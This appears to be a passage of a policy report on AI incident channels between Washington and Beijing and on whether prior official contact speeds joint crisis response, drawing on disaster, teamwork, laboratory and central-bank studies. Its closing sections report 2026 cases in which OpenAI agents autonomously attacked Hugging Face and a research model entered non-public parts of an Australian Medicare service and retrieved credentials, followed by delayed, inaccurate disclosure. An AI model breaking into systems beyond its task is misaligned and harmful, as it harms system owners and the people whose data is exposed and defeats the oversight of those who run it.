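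False alerts are partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose American officials review 1,000 suspicious AI events in a year, and five of them really threaten China. A loose rule catches all five but also flags 2% of the other 995, or about 20. China receives 25 alerts, and four in five are false. A stricter rule flags only two harmless events but catches just three of the dangerous ones. Most alerts are now real, but China hears nothing about two serious threats. (These numbers are invented.)

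A high threshold for urgent notices and a routine channel for the rest would ease this problem. The two governments would still need to set the threshold together, because a sender may prefer one that excludes embarrassing incidents, while the recipient would rather get extra alerts. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, a technical accident could look like an attack.

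The last worry is that Beijing will not answer, as has happened on both military and political lines. Civilian hosts are a sensible precaution, but they do not remove the risk, since Elmgren and Koh's examples include unanswered calls in 1999 and 2001 on the non-military hotline between the two capitals. They also want the channel used regularly outside emergencies, which would help if Chinese leaders allowed the staff to reply when something serious happened.

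A written notice can be useful even without a reply. In the invented case, the port's engineers could search for the server addresses whether or not the foreign ministry answered Washington. But the Americans would not know whether anyone had forwarded the notice. An automatic acknowledgement from the technical office would at least confirm that, without committing Beijing to any explanation of the event.

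### Whose risk framework?

Chinese analysts also want to know who will decide what counts as a risk. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports and methods for testing models. But China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone, Cai says in a quote published by AI Safety in China. Cai also worries that Washington could use AI security as a reason to restrict open models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

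The worry has some basis. McGuire wants the dialogue to lead to agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators also doubted American motives before the September summit. They said Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, and they expected it to tighten its controls on China's AI development anyway.

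MacCarthy and Schonander reject McGuire's approach. They want experts from each country to share their methods without asking for anything in return. They also think the United States should not press China to give up open models, on which most Chinese companies have built their strategy. They would welcome joint work to make these models safer, since users who download a model can remove its safeguards without the developer knowing. Their approach would answer much of Cai's objection, but it would offer little to Americans who consider Chinese open models dangerous in themselves.

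The IAPS design also provides for joint definitions, which should reassure Cai. But the existing work that Elmgren and Koh suggest using for a common notification form comes from the AI Incident Database, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, and the OECD, which China has not joined. If American officials brought a draft based on those three sources, their Chinese counterparts could fairly object from the start that the framework was foreign. The negotiators could instead compare the emergency guide from China's TC260 committee with the Western documents and start with the categories that already match.

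Cai also sets the condition that a few technological powers should not turn AI governance into a closed club. Elmgren and Koh would begin with two countries but leave room for others to join later. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly suggests extending the Lima principle to Britain, France and Russia and then taking it to the United Nations. The two governments could share an incident channel's notification form with other countries from the start and keep the messages private.

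## Whether earlier contact speeds a joint response

The US-Chinese channel, the institutes' network and the unofficial dialogues all depend on the claim that officials who have dealt with each other before will respond together faster. No published study appears to have compared how quickly governments with and without such contact respond to an AI emergency. But researchers have studied earlier contact among disaster agencies, software teams, airline crews and strangers in laboratories, and central bankers left a detailed record of how they worked together in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Most of this evidence concerns the quality of people's work or their opinions of it, and only a little concerns speed.

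### Disaster agencies

Naim Kapucu, who studies emergency management, traced which organisations dealt with each other in New York after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In articles published in 2005 and 2006, Kapucu drew on news coverage, official situation reports and interviews with managers, and concluded that agencies with earlier working ties communicated more easily. This research maps contacts and reports opinions, but it doesn't compare how long requests took between agencies that knew each other and those that did not.

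On the afternoon of September 11, 2001, the building beside the twin towers that housed New York City's emergency operations centre collapsed. Officials opened a replacement on a Hudson River pier about three days later. Kendra and Wachtendorf (2003), in *Elements of Resilience After the World Trade Center Disaster*, attribute this recovery to existing relationships, which made communication easier, and to plentiful outside resources and staff who kept their usual roles. The city was also lucky to have reserved the pier for an exercise on September 12.

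The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, considered the emergency response at the Pentagon mainly a success and credited strong relationships among the responders, a shared command system and a regional approach to emergencies. Many of the fire and police departments around Washington had worked and trained together. New York's police and fire departments had worked in the same city for generations but still ran largely separate operations that day. Warnings from police helicopters about the North Tower did not reach the fire chiefs.

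The Pentagon was a much easier site because it is a low building on ground that police could close off, so the comparison can't show how much the relationships contributed. It does suggest that long acquaintance is of limited use between organisations that see each other as rivals.

*The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (Moynihan, 2009) examines the shared command system, which temporarily puts people from many agencies under one commander. The cases include the Pentagon attack, an outbreak of poultry disease and Hurricane Katrina. Moynihan found that commanders still depended on trust, because agencies kept their own powers and could contest an order. Trust was easier where people had worked together before. After Katrina, far more organisations had to cooperate, and many were strangers to each other. These cases are evidence about the quality of coordination, but they can't show the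 size of any effect, because they are few and very different, and Katrina also wrecked phone lines and roads.

Newer studies use surveys and network analysis. Hu, Knox and Kapucu (2014) compared the planned response network with the actual one after the Boston Marathon bombings, and credited years of joint planning and exercises for the response. *Communication under Fire* (Nowell and Steelman 2015) examined ties between individual responders at three large American wildfires. People who had known each other before a fire were more likely to communicate well during it. This is better evidence than one manager's recollection because the researchers could compare many pairs of people at the same fire. But the responders rated their own communication, and they may have given higher ratings to communication with people they already liked.

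### Teams that have worked together

Ordinary workplaces offer more precise measurements. In *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009) used project records from an Indian software company to measure familiarity as the average number of times each pair of team members had worked together. For example, if Asha and Ben have shared two projects, Asha and Chitra one, and Ben and Chitra none, the team's score is one.

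More familiar teams performed better, while conventional measures of experience were not consistently related to performance. Huckman and Staats later reported in *Harvard Business Review* that a 50% increase in familiarity was associated with 19% fewer defects and 30% smaller deviations from the budget. These outcomes are objective, but they come from planned work lasting months. Managers may also have kept good teams together, so some of the familiarity may have resulted from good performance.

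Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, deal with part of that problem by comparing the same heart surgeons' results at different hospitals. They examined more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons in Pennsylvania, many of whom worked at several hospitals. Patients were less likely to die when their surgeon had recently done more operations at the same hospital, but more operations elsewhere brought no such improvement. The surgeons' general skill can't explain this, since they took it with them from one hospital to the next. Familiar colleagues, equipment and routines may each explain some of it.

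The closest test to a real emergency is a flight simulator study. *Crew Factors in Flight Operations III* (Foushee, Lauber and colleagues, 1986) reports on 20 volunteer airline crews who flew a realistic simulated trip with an unexpected mechanical fault. Half had just finished three days of heavy flying, and the other half had been off duty for at least three days. The tired crews communicated more, and an expert observer rated them higher on several points relevant to safety. Further analysis suggested that they did better because they had recently flown together.

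This result is unusually convincing because fatigue should have produced the opposite. But the pilots in each crew also shared an aim, a language and a set of procedures, and the captain had authority to act, while officials in two capitals have much less in common. The study measured the quality of the response rather than its speed, so the familiar crews were not necessarily faster.

### Strangers in the laboratory

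Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a Collaborative Process*, gave eight pairs of people the same 12 abstract figures. In each pair, one person described their figures in order so that the other, who couldn't see them, could arrange their own copies the same way. Each pair did this six times. The speaker used about 41 words per figure on the first attempt and about eight on the last, by which time the pair had worked out short names that both understood.

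The shorthand two people develop together is of little use to anyone else. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, had pairs act as firms, with a manager describing photographs of offices to an employee as quickly as possible. The pairs became much faster with practice. When the researchers merged the firms, so that a manager also had to work with an employee from another pair, performance dropped. The players had expected the merged firms to do better than they did, and they tended to blame people from the other firm for the poor results. This supports the worry that a successor who inherits a phone number has to start again. The study is also one of the few here that measured speed directly.

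The gain in these tasks came from practice on the same material, which suggests that officials should work through example incidents together as well as meet socially. But a real AI incident would include things that neither side had described before.

Other experiments test whether communication helps people trust each other enough to take a risk. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) let players choose between a safe option with a fixed reward and a risky one that paid more, but only if the other player chose it too. Without messages, pairs almost never settled on the better outcome. When one player could announce a choice, 53% of pairs reached it, and when both could, 91% did.

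The messages were anonymous and came just before the decision, so the players needed a way to communicate but did not need to know each other. They also had no reason to lie, because both earned most by choosing the risky option together. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results from games where each player gains by leaving cooperation to the others. Communication still increased cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The increase was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. This gives some support for meetings over teletypes, although students playing for small sums have much less to lose than governments.

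| Study | Comparison | Result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapucu | Agencies in New York with and without earlier ties | Easier communication | Contacts and opinions |
| Nowell and Steelman | Pairs of responders at three wildfires | Better communication | Responders' own reports |
| Huckman, Staats and Upton | Software teams with more or less shared work | 19% fewer defects for 50% more familiarity | Quality and cost |
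| Foushee and colleagues | 20 airline crews in a simulator | Better handling of a fault, despite fatigue | Quality, as rated by an expert |
| Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs | Eight pairs on their first and sixth attempts | 80% fewer words | Effort, a rough guide to time |
| Weber and Camerer | Pairs before and after a merger | Faster with practice, slower after the merger | Speed |
| Cooper and colleagues | Players with and without messages | From almost none to 91% success | Coordination |

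### Central banks in 2007 and 2008

Central bankers are a good international case because they know each other well. The governors of the main central banks meet every two months at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland. Ben Bernanke and Mervyn King, who led the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) and the Bank of England during the financial crisis, had neighbouring offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1983.

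The central banks' most useful joint tool was the currency swap line. The Fed gives another central bank dollars in exchange for that bank's currency, and they reverse the trade later at the same exchange rate. The other central bank lends the dollars to commercial banks in its country. European banks badly needed dollars in the crisis because they had bought American assets with short-term loans that lenders no longer wanted to renew.

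| Event | Joint action | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on New York and Washington, September 11, 2001 | New or larger dollar lines for the euro area, Britain and Canada | Up to 3 days |
| Money markets seize up, August 9, 2007 | Dollar lines for the euro area and Switzerland, December 12 | 125 days |
| The investment bank Lehman Brothers fails, September 15, 2008 | Larger lines, and new ones for Japan, Britain and Canada, September 18 | 3 days |
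| Same failure | Six central banks cut interest rates together, October 8 | 23 days |

The governors met regularly throughout this period but took anywhere from three days to four months to set up swap lines, so contact alone can't explain the difference. Fed officials discussed swap lines with European central banks in September 2007 but shelved the idea when markets calmed. After Lehman failed, few people doubted that banks abroad needed dollars, and the 2007 agreements could serve as models.

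The rate cut was harder to agree on. Some central banks were still worried about inflation, and the European Central Bank had raised its rate in July 2008. It left the rate unchanged on October 2, six days before joining the cut. Each bank's own decision-makers had to approve its part. Five of the six banks then cut by half a percentage point and the Swiss by a quarter. Earlier contact probably made it easier to agree on one day and one announcement, and the banks can have spent hardly any of the 23 days finding out whom to call.

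### Acquaintance, interests and authority

The Federal Reserve's choice of countries for swap lines helps to separate the effect of earlier contact from that of self-interest. The central banks of Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore received lines in late October 2008. India's central bank, like the other four, belonged to the Bank for International Settlements but did not get one, so membership alone was not enough. In *Selective Swap Arrangements and the Global Financial Crisis*, Aizenman and Pasricha (2010) compared the four countries with other emerging economies and found that the most important factor in their selection was how much American banks had at stake there.

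Officials who knew each other also failed to agree when their interests and laws pulled apart. On the weekend before Lehman failed, American officials hoped that the British bank Barclays would buy it. They talked repeatedly with British ministers and regulators. But Barclays would have had to guarantee Lehman's trades before its shareholders could vote, British regulators would not waive the vote, and the British government feared that taxpayers would end up with the losses. The calls went through and the deal still collapsed. (Better contact might have revealed the British objection sooner, which would have left more time for another plan.)

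Legal authority explains much of the difference between central banks and finance ministries. The Fed could approve a swap line by a vote of its own committee. The US Treasury needed Congress to fund its bank rescue, and the House of Representatives rejected the first bill on September 29 before passing a revised one on October 3. An AI safety institute has less authority than either. Its staff can talk to a foreign counterpart but generally can't order a company to shut down a model, so similar meetings could probably do less for AI than the Basel example suggests.

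### Why the record is hard to read

Governments that already cooperate tend to meet more often, which can make meetings appear to speed a joint response even when they don't. In an invented example, 50 friendly pairs of governments need 10 hours to respond together and 50 hostile pairs need 50 hours, whether or not they meet. If 40 of the friendly pairs and 10 of the hostile pairs meet regularly, the pairs that meet take 18 hours on average, and the others take 42.

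| | Friendly pairs (10 hours) | Hostile pairs (50 hours) | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet regularly | 40 | 10 | 18 hours |
| Do not meet | 10 | 40 | 42 hours |

Meetings appear to speed up the joint response by 24 hours, but they actually have no effect. Comparing friendly pairs of governments only with other friendly pairs would remove this error, but researchers can't easily measure friendliness, and few pairs have relations similar to those between the United States and China.

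Organisers are also more likely to publicise a phone call that stopped a panic than one that changed nothing, so the record may overstate the value of contacts. The unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing are well known, but partly because angry American officials told reporters about them. The record could also understate the value of contacts, because most of the warnings that colleagues pass on quietly may never appear in any history.

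Large international crises are rare and differ from one another, so researchers have only a few cases, such as four central bank episodes or two wars with a working hotline, to test many possible explanations. They then rely on participants' judgement of what helped. Participants notice the colleague who answered the phone, but they may not know about a law or an instruction that had already determined the response. Some also had a stake in the work they were judging, including the Mexican officials who helped write the history of the 2009 flu alert and the people who rated exercises they had just attended.

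### A fairer comparison

Governments could run a trial at modest cost with the staff of AI safety institutes. Researchers would pair duty teams from different countries and randomly choose half of the pairs to spend a week working on test problems together. The teams in the other pairs would each do the same training separately. Every team would get the same glossary and contact list, so the two groups would differ mainly in whether the people knew each other.

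The researchers would also randomly give half of each group written permission to share certain facts without asking a superior. Some months later, they would send every pair an unannounced exercise and record when the first call got an answer, when both teams had the correct explanation and when they agreed on an action. Outside judges who did not know which teams had met would grade the decisions, because teams could respond faster but choose the wrong action. The invented results below show why both changes are worth testing.

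| Hours to agree on an action | Without permission | With permission |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that had not met | 40 | 20 |
| Teams that had met | 34 | 8 |

In this example, meeting beforehand saves six hours when officials must wait for approval to speak and twelve when they don't need it. Researchers could test how a country's interests affect the result by making disclosure embarrassing for one country in some exercises. If the teams that had met were no faster in those exercises, having met would help little in the incidents governments most want to hide.

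Such a trial needs many pairs. A common rule of thumb is to divide the standard deviation of the results by the effect researchers hope to detect, square that ratio, and multiply by 16 to get the number of pairs per group. If response times have a standard deviation of 12 hours, detecting a saving of 12 hours takes about 16 pairs per group, and detecting a saving of six hours takes about 64. The ten members of the institutes' network can form only 45 different pairs, so they would have to repeat the exercise with new staff. The members are also mostly friendly with each other, so the results might not hold for the United States and China.

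Staff rotation offers an easier way to test whether established contacts speed a response. Diplomats and military attachés often leave on a fixed schedule, whatever the state of relations. If embassies recorded how long they waited for answers to routine requests, researchers could see whether answers slowed each time an experienced contact left.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Neither of the year's two best-documented AI incidents cleanly tests whether earlier contact speeds a joint response, but the dates of both are known. Any government could have read about the July attack from July 16, when Hugging Face disclosed it. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly acknowledged by July 22 that its models were responsible.

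It is much harder to establish when either company first spoke privately to an American official, or whether the US government then warned its allies. There was no federal reporting rule, so the companies could choose whether to contact the government.

OpenAI might have noticed a problem earlier. Its agents had begun communicating with each other in unexpected ways in May and had caused an outage in early July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. An official who spoke to OpenAI's engineers every week might have heard about the outage, but the engineers would have had to see it as a possible sign of danger rather than an ordinary fault.

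In a joint response, the victim has to believe the other side, and Hugging Face did believe OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A foreign government with reason to suspect American intelligence might have been harder to persuade.

### The Medicare statistics service

The second incident involved a foreign government's systems. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research Australian spending on skin medicines. The model had difficulty finding the figures and entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the service, did not notice. OpenAI found the access only in a review begun after the Hugging Face attack, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

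Emails and text messages that the Australian government later gave to parliament make the next steps unusually clear. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses Australian time. (Other accounts date the access to June 18, probably because of the time difference.)

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | OpenAI's model enters the Medicare service |
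| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff see the email in a daily check |
| September 14 | Staff begin to check the report after a weekend |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness, and the agency tells Australia's signals intelligence agency |
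| About September 19 | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have all heard |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) collects the press reports that describe the notices to the signals agency and to OpenAI. OpenAI's models had also obtained data from other Australian bodies. The company told Victoria's health department on September 10, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on September 18, and the federal health statistics institute on September 24. OpenAI said the last case had not met its threshold for disclosure because the data seemed to be public, but it did not explain what the threshold was.

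The news reached the prime minister's office about 92 days after the access. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not recorded the incident. It then waited at least 29 days before sending the email, and the Australian government took another nine to tell its own leaders. A direct line to the right official on September 10 could have saved at most those nine days, or about 10% of the total. If OpenAI had phoned that official on August 12, it would have saved 38 days, or about 41%. No contact in Canberra could have shortened the first 54 days, because neither side knew what to ask.

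Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company waited 29 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Finding someone to contact had little to do with the delay. Kwon now thinks it is better to warn with partial information, and agreed that without a warning the breach might have gone undiscovered, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Despite the wait, the first notice was inaccurate. The September email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but OpenAI later said the model had retrieved some.

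OpenAI had senior contacts in Australia, but it sent this warning to an inbox meant for the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September, and Marles said that Altman did not mention the incident. It isn't publicly known whether Altman knew about it by then. In May 2025, an official at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had also suggested that agencies meet a senior visitor from OpenAI, according to an email the department released. The email doesn't show whether they did.

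Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later complained to Altman about the late disclosure and described the incident in a speech at the United Nations. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). By early October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Bot Mutiny's collection of reports includes no mention of a warning from the US government to Australia, though one could have come privately. The date when Washington learned of the Medicare case is not public.

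The two sides have also not settled what happened. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that researchers doubt the model needed to hack the service, because the website may have directed visitors to the data. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the model's activity logs when the article appeared. Officials who knew each other might have compared logs privately before the prime minister spoke, but they might also have agreed to keep an embarrassing error quiet.

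Part of the nine-day delay came from how Australian officials understood the event. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government had well-tested procedures for malicious cyberattacks, but had not designed them for an AI model that broke in while doing research. Because officials were unsure whether the incident was new, its wider importance did not get early attention across government. Services Australia may also have had its own weaknesses. An earlier audit by the national audit office (ANAO), *Management of cyber security incidents*, found the agency poorly placed to keep working or recover after a significant cyber incident, and the agency agreed to ten recommendations. But the audit's main finding is about recovery and doesn't explain why news travelled slowly in September.

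PM&C's review recommends that the government explore staff exchanges with AI companies and consider requiring them to report safety incidents within a set time. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but that did not create a reporting duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Staff exchanges might help a company find the right official. A deadline would do more to shorten the 29 days, provided it ran from when the company first had evidence, not from the end of a full investigation.

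The same gap would affect the channel between Washington and Beijing. If OpenAI's model had entered a Chinese health service in June and the company had kept the same timetable, American officials might have had nothing to send until September.
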